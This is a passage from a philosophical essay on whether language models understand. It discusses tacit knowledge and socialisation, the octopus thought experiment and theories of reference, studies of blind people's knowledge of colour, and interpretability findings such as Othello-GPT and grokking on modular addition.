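Collins himself made the remark about training, and the physicists supplied the rest. Collins and Thorne regard almost all of these judgments as tacit. They think that scientists acquire them mainly by talking in small groups of experts, and that language models cannot do so because they have no access to those conversations.

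But several of the reasons refer to things that are recorded in writing. A library catalogue can show that a journal is obscure, and a database can show who cites whom. Collins and Thorne allow that a model might arrive at similar criteria from the written record. They object that physicists would not accept a statistical measure of prominence in place of their own judgment, because such a measure would also exclude every radical new idea.

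The physicists' own criteria have the same defect, since someone who ignores papers by unfamiliar authors will sometimes ignore a good one. One of the physicists mentioned the risk of "missing an unknown Einstein", and another thought it possible but unlikely that the author had seen something everyone else had missed. Experts do make exceptions, as when they gave Weber a hearing for his claim that his type of detector was far more sensitive than anyone had believed. Collins and Thorne use him to illustrate how earned respect helps. A model would also have to make such exceptions in the right cases. Collins and Thorne infer from how the physicists learned to do this that a model couldn't, and they do not report asking any model to assess the paper.

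Collins and Thorne asked a panel of models whether vaccines cause autism, and every model answered no. They attribute this to the strong consensus in the written record, possibly with corrections by the developers. Their explanation is plausible, but most people who reject the link also rely on a consensus among researchers they have never met. The result shows that models can reproduce a settled judgment, but not whether they can make one on a question that is still unsettled. Collins and Thorne argue, partly from an experiment with a probability puzzle, that models improve mainly because people write down more solutions.

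### Unwritten information

Another of their examples helps show what a reader of publications would miss. Scientists trying to build an early type of gas laser, the TEA laser, often worked from circuit diagrams. They naturally put a heavy capacitor on the bench and ran a lead up to the top electrode, and the laser failed. Scientists who had spent time with a successful group tended to copy its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down just above the electrode. This kept the lead short and its inductance (its resistance to sudden changes in current) low, so the laser could work. People could follow the habit without knowing why it mattered, and the explanation in terms of inductance became widely understood only later.

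In this case the unsuccessful builders lacked a piece of information, the position of the capacitor. They could get it through conversation, but a photograph might have worked as well. A recording of the successful group might have left it out, since people seldom mention what they take for granted. Collins and Thorne accept that tacit knowledge of this kind can become explicit, but they argue that researchers keep producing more of it, so anyone who relies on publications will always be behind. That is a disadvantage at the frontier of a science. But a physicist who works alone and learns only from journals has the same disadvantage, and we wouldn't usually conclude that she doesn't understand physics.

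Collins has a better argument when the knowledge is a sense of what a group currently takes seriously. That sense changes as members argue, and no photograph would show it. But members express much of it when they talk to each other, so a learner with access to their conversations could in principle pick up much of it.

### Learning what truth demands

Collins also objects to how a language model's learning begins. He divides human socialisation into three rough stages. In the family, a small child learns to speak and acquires moral concepts. At school she learns to read and write and meets some technical ideas. In higher education or an apprenticeship she learns the language and skills of a specialism. A language model, he says, starts well into the school stage, with written text from the internet, and has no equivalent of the family stage.

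Collins speculates that children learn what truth is from their families. A parent calls a rattle a rattle every time. If the parent called it a rattle one day, a dog the next and then a mother, the child would never learn to name things and might never learn that the world is stable. Collins thinks this consistency gives the child her first idea of telling the truth, on which the rest of her moral understanding depends. He sees something similar in scientific research, where small groups of people who trust one another have to agree on what they are looking at before they can build on it.

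When Collins asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books as his. One had the wrong title and date, one didn't seem to exist, and two were altered versions of other people's books. He concluded that ChatGPT did not know what truth was, and he attributed this to its not having had a childhood.

Collins thinks that consciousness alone would not solve the problem. He imagines a conscious newborn who can miraculously read and who has the whole internet instead of a family. He thinks she would form no stable picture of the world either, because the internet contains every possible opinion and gives her no guidance about which to trust.

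The example neatly separates socialisation from consciousness, but Collins's verdict on the baby is only a guess. People on the internet disagree about vaccines but almost never about whether a rattle is a dog. He says that models learn fluent English because nearly everyone whose writing they learn from is fluent. By the same reasoning, they could learn the many ordinary facts that nearly everyone gets right.

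Collins is more persuasive about honesty, which he calls moral truth and which means a determination to tell other people the truth. A learner could know many facts without having it. But a lack of honesty doesn't prevent understanding. A fraudulent accountant may understand tax law very well, and her fraud may depend on that understanding. If Collins is right that models have no commitment to truth, we have a reason to check their output, but it doesn't follow that they can't understand an explanation.

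Developers try to supply something like a conscience during post-training. Collins calls this retrospective socialisation and compares the programmers to surrogate parents. He doubts that it adequately replaces a childhood, and he worries that a few wealthy owners will decide what it contains.

In 2026 Collins, Thorne, Robert Evans and Paul Newbury published a classification of 13 weaknesses of language models. They trace all 13 to one main cause, the sources from which models get their information. Three of the weaknesses are failures of reflexivity, which includes assessing one's own expertise before making a claim. Four arise in the way models interact with people, and six are simple technical mistakes. Cardiff Metropolitan University's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026) describes two of the ideas behind the classification. Children acquire a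 "classroom sensibility", which helps them judge whether evidence is sufficient and when to admit uncertainty. Models instead have a "response imperative" and tend to answer whether or not they have a reliable basis.

The paper gives an example of each weakness. Examples can show that models fail in these ways, but not that a lack of socialisation causes the failures. The response imperative, for instance, might come from training that rewards an answer more than an admission of ignorance. If so, developers could reduce it by changing the rewards. InstructGPT's non-committal answers, which Titus discussed, suggest that training can at least make a model decline to answer.

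### What if models could join the conversation?

If models lack only the information in experts' talk, developers could train them on recordings of meetings, private messages and long interviews. Collins and Thorne agree that models could acquire more tacit knowledge this way, but they consider it dangerous. Scientists control who takes part in their discussions, but a model trained on all available speech would learn from cranks as well as specialists, and they think developers could not correct so much material afterwards. This is a reason to choose the recordings carefully, but it doesn't show that a model couldn't learn from them.

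A model given a transcript of the physicists' conversations could learn what they said to one another, but it couldn't ask them a question, as Collins asked Barish about power recycling, and no one would correct it when it misunderstood. Collins and Thorne also imagine a model that takes part in the conversations, as Collins did. They think it would still lack an apprenticeship in physics as a whole before entering the specialism, which Collins also lacked. In their view, people learn from society in a structured order, while models take in text haphazardly.

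Experiments could separate these possibilities. Developers could train one copy of a model on the publications of a group of physicists, train another on the publications and the group's recorded conversations, and ask both to sort new papers into those worth reading and those to ignore. If the recordings brought the second copy's choices close to the physicists', the first copy had lacked information. If the recordings didn't help, but a third copy improved after the physicists talked with it and corrected it, taking part would matter in its own right. Collins and Thorne suggest using models to study socialisation, since researchers could try upbringings that would be unethical to impose on a child.

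Collins leaves open the possibility that machines could be socialised. In 2024 he wrote that a model with a human-like moral sense would have to be "brought up" in a regular family, much as researchers once raised the chimpanzees Washoe and Nim Chimpsky to try to teach them language. The model would need to understand speech and recognise objects at least as well as a physically disabled child does, and he thought future technology might make both possible. He was not sure this would work, but found it hard to see how anything else could.

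An anonymous referee told Collins that his paper was already out of date because a newer ChatGPT no longer invented books for him. Collins replied that a developer could have fixed this by checking titles against a list, and he wanted to know how the improvement had come about before he would change his mind. This was reasonable, because a list of titles would teach a model nothing about truth. But he did not require such an explanation in his own case. The physicists who judged his seven answers had only the answers to go on, and Collins took their failure to pick him out as evidence that he understood the physics.

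## Whether words alone can teach what words are about

Unlike Collins or Madeleine, a network that trains only on text has no senses, so a sceptic can doubt that it ever learns what its words are about, however fluent it becomes. This is a doubt about semantic understanding, and its best-known defence is a thought experiment about an octopus.

### The octopus and the bear

Gomes and Shyam criticise a story that Bender and Koller published in 2020, about an octopus that taps the cable between two islanders and learns to predict their replies. One day the octopus starts answering one islander in the other's place. The islander may not notice while they are only chatting, but then writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with only some sticks to hand. Bender and Koller think the octopus could not give useful advice, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are. They also think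 it could not recognise a coconut, however often the islanders had mentioned coconuts.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation, M ⊆ E × I. It is a set of pairs, each joining an expression from the set E to a communicative intent from the set I, which is what a speaker wants to get across. An intent is usually about something outside language, such as a bear. Their argument can be put like this:

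1. To learn what expressions mean is to learn which intents go with which expressions.
2. A learner trained only on text receives expressions but no intents.
3. Nobody can learn how two sets of things are paired from examples of only one set.
4. So a learner trained only on text cannot learn what expressions mean.

The conclusion depends on the third premise. That premise would be true if words were like cloakroom tickets, because you can't learn anything about the coats from a list of ticket numbers. But what people write depends on what they are writing about. They describe bears chasing people and coconuts falling on people, and hardly ever the reverse. So text contains some evidence about what words are about, and the question is how much a learner can recover from it.

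The story makes this hard to judge because O has so little to read. In *The Singleton Fallacy*, Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021) imagine that the octopus is also connected to a transatlantic internet cable and reads the world's web traffic for 20 years. It might then have something sensible to say about bears and sticks, though it still couldn't recognise either. They think "understanding" covers several abilities. A person who understands the word "door" can use it in sentences, point to a door, and realise that someone who calls out "door!" while carrying a heavy load wants help. They grant that a model trained only on text could never pick out a door in the world, but deny that understanding consists only of this ability.

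The bear is therefore a poor test, and the coconut is a better one. Good advice about bears is itself text, so an octopus that has read widely might supply it.

### Elms, beeches and borrowed reference

People fail the coconut test for many of their own words. The philosopher Hilary Putnam described a speaker who can't tell an elm from a beech. If the speaker points to an elm and says "This is a beech", he has said something false. So his word "beech" must refer to beeches, even though nothing he knows distinguishes them from elms. Putnam explained that the speaker defers to experts, using "beech" for whatever trees they use it for.

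Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this idea to language models. They imagine Luke, who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until he reads a single sentence saying that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. Luke texts this to a friend. Kurt Gödel actually proved it, so Luke's claim is false, but it is still about Peano. Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel, so that belief can't be what makes the name refer to Peano. In their view, the name refers to Peano because Luke got it from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano, whereas the same sentence traced in the sand by ants, by chance, would not be about anyone.

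Suppose a language model trains on Luke's sentence and produces a similar one. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the model's lack of experience doesn't prevent it from referring to Peano, since Luke has no experience of Peano either. The model's input consists of words that people have used to refer to things, and that history may connect its output to the same things even if the model can't detect the history. Whether the model's words refer depends on whether it belongs to the linguistic community, as Luke does and the ants don't.

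One reason to doubt that a language model belongs to a speech community is that speakers may need certain intentions. Luke may need at least an implicit intention to use the name "Peano" as other people do. He doesn't need to intend it to pick out whoever fits his beliefs, because then he would be referring to Gödel. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models have such intentions, and warn against asking more of a model than of a small child, who can refer to things without being able to explain what reference is.

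Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right that a model's words can refer, this doesn't refute the octopus argument, because Bender and Koller's main claim is that a learner can't find out from text how words and meanings are paired. Mandelkern and Linzen note this difference and argue only that the words could have referents, whether or not the model has learned what they are. Borrowed reference requires very little understanding. A botanist and Putnam's speaker refer to the same trees, but the botanist has a much better grasp of what an elm is.

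Putnam's speaker has also seen other trees. He relies on others only for the difference between two kinds, whereas a text-only model would have to rely on them for everything. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine a person in nearly the model's position. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, with only a screen that shows him text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. He learns to use it competently, and writes things like "Get me out of here!" Most of us would accept that his words are about the world outside. But his competence is an assumption of the story, so it is no evidence that someone could learn a language this way. Unlike a model, Izzy also has a human brain.

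### The case that a model's outputs mean nothing

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny that language models can borrow reference from human speakers. They argue that words have literal meaning on a particular occasion only if someone produces them with the right intentions, and that language models have no such intentions.

They support the first claim with ambiguous sentences. A woman called Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would call her statement false, so what she meant by "bat" seems to determine what she said. If a model produced the sentence with no intention either way, nothing would settle which kind of bat it was about.

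Hattangadi and Schoubye think deference doesn't avoid the problem, because deferring also takes an intention. They cite Saul Kripke, who thought that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" must intend to use it for the same man. If she gives the name to her pet aardvark instead, she is no longer referring to the emperor. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever propose that a system's word refers, without any intention, to the main source of the information associated with it in training. Hattangadi and Schoubye reply that the main source for "Muhammad" might be a famous boxer. A model that told a customer named Muhammad his credit score would then be talking about the boxer. This is a good objection to looking only at training, but a principle that also counted the customer record the model is using at the time would give the right answer.

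The intentions that Hattangadi and Schoubye require can be implicit. A child has such an intention if her concept of the animal explains why she says "bat". They give several reasons for thinking that a model has nothing similar. Its tokens often don't match words or other units of meaning, it has a single vector for all the meanings of "bat", and its training rewards only prediction.

These reasons are weaker than they look. The babies who listened to "bidaku" also heard a stream that wasn't divided into words, so a learner can start without the right units and find them later. A network starts with the same vector for every "bat", but its later layers adjust that vector to fit the surrounding words, so its state when it predicts the next token can depend on whether the passage is about caves or cricket. Titus's criterion roughly requires that such a state explain the network's output in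 the way Sita's concept explains hers. Experimenters have to look inside models to find out whether it does.

Hattangadi and Schoubye argue that a model's outputs seem meaningful because readers supply the meaning. If someone asks which mammals can fly and a model replies that bats can, the reader takes "bats" to mean the animals and may learn something true. They call this ersatz meaning, because the reader is in effect pretending that a competent speaker wrote the reply. On their view, the reply itself isn't true, and neither is a model's statement that Canberra is the capital of Australia. This is a serious drawback of the theory, since people check such answers and act on them just as they do with an encyclopedia.

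Lederman and Mahowald compared models with photocopiers but thought that models are also sensitive to whether text is intelligible. Hattangadi and Schoubye have a better argument against this view. They imagine a community that speaks English*, which has the grammar of English but very different meanings. If the community's texts had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights. Hattangadi and Schoubye conclude that models are sensitive to the statistics and not to intelligibility.

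The example is also the purest case of the octopus argument's third premise, since identical texts have different meanings. But Putnam described people in a similar position. On his Twin Earth, the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, nothing in the speakers' beliefs distinguished the two liquids, but each community's word "water" referred to its own liquid. Putnam's followers take this to show that reference depends partly on things outside the speaker, and nobody concludes that the word referred to nothing.

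English* is also harder to construct than it sounds. Suppose "bear" means coconut in English*. Its speakers still write that bears chase people, sleep through the winter and protect their young, so "chase", "sleep" and "young" must change their meanings too, and then so must every word that occurs with those. Fewer sensible reinterpretations fit as the amount of text grows. There may always be more than one, but far fewer fit a whole library than a list of cloakroom tickets.

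### Meaning as a role among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, make a different objection to the octopus argument. They think it assumes that words get their meaning mainly from what they refer to. Many meaningful words and phrases, such as "justice" and "perpetual motion machine", refer to nothing we could point at. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" isn't limited to the little paper squares we have seen. Stamps could be made of glass, or be larger than a house for very large parcels, and intelligent ants might use scents. We would recognise these as stamps because somebody pays for them and attaches them to a letter or parcel to get it delivered.

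Piantadosi and Hill argue that a word's meaning comes largely from its conceptual role, which is how the concept connects with other concepts. The concept of a postage stamp, for example, connects with payment, letters and delivery. Similarly, the equation f = m · a relates force, mass and acceleration without fully defining any of them, and most people who use it can't say what mass ultimately is. Piantadosi and Hill infer that we can't tell what a model means from its design or its training data, because meaning depends on how the model's internal states relate to one another.

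Piantadosi and Hill also explain how text could teach conceptual roles. An astronomer can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. Similarly, people's concepts shape what they write, so a learner might partly reconstruct the concepts from the writing. They cite a study in which a model trained on text arranged colour words in much the same pattern as colours have in human vision. In another, a model needed only a few examples of real colours to line up its pattern with the real one.

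A model in this position is like someone who has an accurate map of a town but doesn't know where on it she is. With two or three landmarks, she could use the map to find everything else. This is a serious problem for the third premise, because a few pairs could be enough to fix the rest. But the model would still need some pairs.

Hattangadi and Schoubye object that structure is too common to provide meaning. A word that follows the logical rules for "and" joins two sentences into one that is true only when both are true. An electrical circuit can have the same structure, with high and low voltage in place of true and false, but it doesn't mean "and". The objection is convincing for a rule with two values, which fits countless systems, but a structure that connects thousands of concepts fits far fewer.

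In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) gives evidence that such structures carry information about what words stand for. Researchers have extracted bilingual dictionaries from word vectors without supervision by matching the patterns of two languages, which they couldn't have done if the patterns were arbitrary. Søgaard calls this weak reference because it connects a model's words to another representation of the world, not to the world itself. He suggests that words may get their reference in different ways. Colour words fit naturally into a pattern, whereas a name like "Peano" depends more on the chain of speakers who passed it on.

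Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, which matters for some concepts and not others. They accept that the octopus lacks parts of the role of "coconut", such as what coconuts look like. So their disagreement with Bender and Koller is about how much is missing, which experiments can help answer.

### What people born blind know about appearance

John Locke thought that no amount of explanation could make a blind person understand colour. She might learn to say that marigolds are yellow but think "yellow" describes how they feel. Psychologists can now check this by studying people blind since birth, who have heard sighted people talk about appearance all their lives.

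In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) tested 20 adults born blind and two groups of sighted adults, 20 in the laboratory and 35 online. Participants used cards with animal names in Braille or print to rank 13 animals by size and 15 by height, and to sort 30 into piles by shape, skin texture and colour.

The blind and sighted groups' average rankings of animals by size and height were nearly identical, but individual blind people agreed less with the online group's ranking. Their agreement averaged 50% for size and 30% for height, compared with 81% and 62% for sighted people in the laboratory. The blind participants also drew fewer distinctions between particular animals. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, both groups judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only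 the sighted group judged bears to be larger than cows.

The sorting tasks tested how blind people had learned all this. If they had mainly remembered descriptions, they should agree most with sighted people about whatever sighted people find easiest to describe. Kim and colleagues measured ease of description with an index that is higher when people use fewer words and agree on them more.

| Feature | How consistently sighted people described it | Correlation between blind and sighted groups' sorting |
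|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.35 |

Contrary to the prediction, the groups disagreed most about colour, the easiest feature to describe. Sighted people put polar bears, sheep and swans in a white pile, and pigs and flamingos in a pink one. The blind group made no such piles.

Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can work out that it has wings and feathers. The blind participants seemed to think that bats have the texture of mammals and the shape of birds. This method fails for colour, because closely related animals often have different colours. The blind group seems to have tried it anyway, since their colour piles correlated weakly with how closely the animals are related (0.21), while the sighted group's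 showed almost no correlation (0.03).

Molly Lewis, Martin Zettersten and Gary Lupyan replied that the statistics of language could be another source of visual knowledge. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*. "Yellow" and "ripe" both often occur with "banana", so a listener could come to connect yellow with ripeness even if nobody has stated the connection. Learning from such statistics is hard to distinguish from inference by kind, because people tend to talk about related animals in similar ways. A blind woman could group crows with pigeons because she knows that both are birds, or because she has heard similar things about both.

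In another reply, *Sighted people’s language is not helpful for blind individuals’ acquisition*, Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) argued that what sighted people say doesn't help blind people learn the typical colours of animals. If so, the table is weaker evidence against learning from descriptions, because it records how consistently people describe a colour when asked, not how often they mention it. For example, anyone can say that a polar bear is white, but people seldom have a reason to.

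In 2021 Kim, Bedny and two colleagues distinguished knowing the colours of things from reasoning about colour. Hauptman and colleagues report that in one study only half the blind participants said that bananas are yellow and polar bears are white, while all the sighted participants did. But both groups thought two stop signs were more likely to share a colour than two cars. Drivers use a stop sign's colour to recognise it, whereas a car works equally well in any colour.

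The participants might have heard people talk about stop signs, so the experimenters also invented objects. The Brighter Side's *Blind people can’t see color but understand it the same way* describes two of them, a spiky green gem the size of a hand and a triangular yellow gadget the size of a thumb. Blind and sighted people gave the same judgments when asked how likely another object of the same kind was to be the same colour, though nobody could have told them the answer.

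This experiment is the best evidence against Locke. He expected blind people to learn isolated facts about colour without understanding it, but the blind participants lacked some of the facts and could still reason about colour as sighted people do. They seem to know what colour is for and why some things have a fixed colour, which is part of explanatory understanding. The experiment doesn't show that they know what yellow looks like.

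### What models learn about appearance from text

Hauptman and colleagues asked 19 adults born blind, 59 sighted adults and a text-only version of GPT-4 to estimate how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in 30 pairs of similar shape. In each pair, having many colours helped one object serve its purpose but not the other. For instance, a fairy tale book should be colourful to attract children, but an instruction manual needn't be.

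Sighted people, blind people and GPT-4 all gave more colours to objects that benefit from colour. Individual sighted people's estimates had an average correlation of 0.72 with those of a separate sighted group, compared with 0.59 for individual blind people. GPT-4's estimates had an average correlation of about 0.5 with those of individual people, both sighted and blind. Its most obvious mistake was giving scrapbooking tape far more colours than people did.

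The explanations differed more than the numbers. A sighted person said that the fairy tale books at home were colourful, and a blind person said that colours catch a child's attention. GPT-4 also mentioned making stories more engaging. But it explained its answer about manuals by referring to "most I've seen", although it had not seen any and presumably got the phrase from people who had. Its explanation is therefore poor evidence of how it reached its estimate. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4 uses a causal model of colour or relies on its enormous memory.

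They describe GPT-4 as trained exclusively on text, but OpenAI has not published its training details, and other versions accept pictures. The result is still useful because it is hard to see how a model could recover these judgments without help from text.

Models can also do better than blind people on plain facts. GPT-4 gives brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls. Hauptman and colleagues report a study by Liu and colleagues in which some smaller models answer "green" for bananas, because people mention a banana's colour more often when it is unusual. Blind people don't seem to make this mistake. A learner that only counted words couldn't tell a common colour from a remarkable one, so the larger models must have learned to correct for what writers leave out, or else have memorised enough direct statements about colour.

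Xu and colleagues (2025) compared how models and people rated about 4,400 words on many features. The models' ratings were closest to people's on features that don't depend on the senses or on movement, such as how pleasant something is. They matched less well on sensory features, and worst on motor features, such as how much we use our hands or feet to act on a thing. Models that had also learned from images were closer to people on visual features.

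We would expect this pattern if text records some kinds of experience better than others. People write a lot about whether holidays are pleasant but little about how their fingers move when they tie a shoelace, perhaps because readers already know. More text might close some of the gap, and the improvement with images suggests that another source can too. Piantadosi and Hill cite earlier studies in which models trained on several kinds of data matched human judgments better than models trained on text alone.

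Titus doesn't think images solve the problem, because an arrangement of coloured dots is no more a cat than the word "cat" is. But we also see cats indirectly, since light from the cat reaches the eye and the brain has to work out what is there. A photograph also depends causally on the cat in a way that a description written from memory does not. A model that learns to match words to photographs can pick out a coconut it has never seen before, at least in a picture, which the octopus could not do.

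### How far the comparison reaches

Blind people use words to fill gaps in the knowledge they get from their other senses and their bodies. Defenders of language models often cite them as proof that words can replace experience, but the evidence supports only part of this claim. A woman born blind can stroke a cat, feel the shape of a toy elephant and hear how far away a dog is. When someone tells her that a lion is like a very large cat, she already knows what a cat is and what "large" means. A text-only model has no such experience to build on.

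In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, researchers asked blind and sighted people to express concepts in silent gestures. Blind people gestured less often than sighted people for animals and for objects we don't handle, but just as often for things we do handle. So blind people's knowledge of shape and size is weak evidence for what words alone can teach, since they learn about both by touch.

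Colour is better evidence because only sight detects it. Blind people must have learned most of what they know about it from language, directly or by inference. But to reason that a stop sign needs a fixed colour, a blind person must know that signs stand beside roads, that drivers need to notice them quickly, and that accidents hurt. She also knows what it is like to search for something and to be warned. She can know all this without sight, but she may not have learned it from words alone.

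The comparison with people born blind refutes one version of the sceptic's argument, that nobody can understand a word without experience of what it stands for. Their judgments about stop signs and invented gems show that they largely understand "red" and "transparent". A sceptic therefore has to hold that a learner needs experience of something, though not of everything. This position is reasonable and close to Harnad's account of verbal grounding, but the sceptic must still say how much experience is enough. The studies of colour words suggest that for some subjects the amount may be small.

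A learner with no experience at all is a different case, and no human could provide evidence about it, since even Izzy would feel hunger. Text-only models are the only such learners we have. They know much more about how things look than the octopus story would lead us to expect, but they still can't pick out a coconut. Whether they understand what coconuts are depends on how they produce their answers, because either a store of other people's descriptions or a connected picture of the world could produce the sentence "Coconuts are brown and hairy."

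## What training on prediction leaves inside a model

Two systems can produce the same sentences in very different ways. Block's machine, which looks up replies that other people wrote, is an extreme case. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block starts from all the strings of sentences that a person could type in an hour, an enormous but finite number. Programmers record on tape every string that reads as a conversation in which one party's replies make sense. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, chooses one at random and types that string's next sentence. When the person answers, the machine repeats the process with the strings that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

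The machine would give sensible answers for an hour, and with a longer tape it would pass a longer test. Block thought it would still have "the intelligence of a toaster". If it made a clever pun, a programmer had thought of that pun beforehand. Block compared the machine with Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, so his brilliant games are not evidence of how well he plays.

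Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. He didn't require the system to work as people do. He thought that if engineers built a machine that could learn and solve problems, the intelligence would be the machine's own, just as a person's intelligence is her own however much her parents did to develop it. He was writing about intelligence, but the point applies to understanding too. A machine that finds its replies on a tape would only be looking up an explanation of the tides, even if the explanation were perfect.

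Nobody could build this machine. Even if people used only 1,000 different sentences, a conversation of ten sentences could go in 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, ways. A real system that converses well must therefore produce many answers from limited storage. It might do this by grasping how things are connected or by using a large collection of crude shortcuts, and a short conversation may not reveal which. To find out, researchers have to look inside the system or give it tasks on which the two methods would produce different answers.

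### Finding a concept inside a network

Beckmann and Queloz sort what researchers have found inside models into three levels of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects different descriptions of a thing to a single internal representation. It has state-of-the-world understanding if it links those representations in ways that match the facts, for example by linking Marie Curie to physics. It has principled understanding if it has a compact procedure that covers many facts.

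The evidence for concepts comes from a network's activations, the numbers its units take on as it processes a text. We can picture the activations of one layer as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit. Many researchers think that a feature, the network's counterpart of a concept, is a direction in this space. The further the point lies in the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, the more strongly the network represents the bridge. A network needs far more features than it has units, so the features' directions overlap, and one unit may contribute to hundreds of features.

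To separate the features, researchers train a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It learns to reproduce one layer's activations through its own, much larger set of units, and training penalizes it for using more than a few of them at a time. If the model uses only a few features for each text, the penalty encourages the autoencoder to give each feature its own unit. Researchers can then check which texts activate a unit most.

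Researchers at Anthropic found millions of features in the model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in words and pictures. A feature for famous landmarks would also respond to the bridge, so they checked that this one reached its highest values only for the bridge. To test whether the feature affected what the model wrote, they fixed it at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form. The model wrote that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

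Without such an intervention, researchers could not rule out that the feature was a by-product the model never used. A by-product of that kind would fail Titus's Functioning Criterion, which requires that the meanings of a system's states explain its behaviour. The experiment shows that the feature can affect the output. It is weaker evidence about what the feature normally does, because ten times the maximum is far outside the feature's usual range. Researchers also disagree about how reliable sparse autoencoders are. One team found that the autoencoders seem to reveal features even in networks whose weights are still random.

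Beckmann and Queloz cite early evidence of features inside models that track how confident a model is in an answer. This evidence counts against the claim by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that nothing inside a model corresponds to the words "I'm not sure".

### A board that the model never saw

The clearest evidence that a network can keep track of a changing situation comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can change discs all over the board, so a player who hears only the list of moves has to work hard to track who holds which square.

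Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from lists of moves in Othello games. It never saw a board, and nobody told it the rules. Beckmann and Queloz report that it reliably produced legal moves, even in games that began with an opening the researchers had removed from its training data. That opening leads to a quarter of all possible games, so the model can't have been repeating memorised games.

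Li and colleagues then trained probes, small classifiers that predict the state of each square from the model's activations. Simple probes failed to tell black discs from white ones, but more complicated probes got as few as 1.7% of squares wrong. A second team found that simple probes worked almost perfectly when trained to classify discs as "mine" (the player about to move) or "yours" (the opponent).

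Probes can pick up information that a network never uses, so both teams also changed the model's internal board. When they altered the activations to change a disc's colour or remove it, the model produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. This is better evidence than the example of the model that claimed to be a bridge, because the researchers made a small change and correctly predicted its specific effect.

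### From memorised sums to a procedure

At the level of principles, the best-understood case is a small network that learned to add modulo 113. Neel Nanda and colleagues describe it in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Adding modulo 113 works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which is one full turn plus 13, so the answer is 13.

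There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers to add. The researchers trained the network on some of these pairs and their answers, then tested it on the rest. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026), a later experiment on the same sums, used 30% of the pairs (about 3,830) for training and the rest (about 8,939) for testing.

Nanda's network soon got every training pair right but did badly on pairs it hadn't seen. It had memorised its examples, like a tiny version of Block's machine. More training seemed to make no difference for a long time. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late improvement grokking.

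By examining the network's weights, the researchers worked out how it now found its answers:

1. It turns each number into an angle. For the number a, it computes cos(wₖa) and sin(wₖa), where wₖ = 2πk/113. The whole number k is called the frequency.
2. It combines the two numbers using the standard formulas for adding angles:
   - cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) sin(wₖb)
   - sin(wₖ(a + b)) = sin(wₖa) cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa) sin(wₖb)
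3. It gives each possible answer c a score of cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only if c is correct.
4. It does this for several frequencies, adds up the scores and picks the c with the highest total.

Millière and Buckner describe the basic idea as representing numbers by rotations and composing them. At a frequency of 1, for example, 55 becomes an angle of about 175° and 71 an angle of about 226°. They add up to 401°, which points the same way as 41°, the angle for 13. The network doesn't need to subtract 113, because 113 corresponds to a full turn, which leaves the direction unchanged.

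With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. At a frequency of 1, for example, 12 and 14 each score 0.998. Higher frequencies separate neighbouring numbers better, but they give some numbers further away nearly the same score as the right answer. Nanda's network used five frequencies. This table gives the scores of three possible answers to 55 + 71, assuming for simplicity that all five frequencies count equally.

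| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 14 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.967 |
| 21 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.395 |

The number 21 comes very close to 13 at two of the frequencies, but the others rule it out. The same calculation works for any pair, whether or not the network has seen it.

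To find out when the procedure developed, the researchers disabled the parts of the network that carried it out, at various points in training, and measured how well the rest performed. They also disabled the rest and measured how well those parts performed alone. The network memorised its examples first and then built the procedure. Accuracy on new pairs stayed low while the memorised answers interfered with the procedure, and jumped only when those answers faded. They faded because of weight decay, a penalty on large weights that favours simpler solutions, and the networks didn't grok without a penalty of this kind. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) similarly treats the change as a competition between a part of the network that memorises and a part that generalises.

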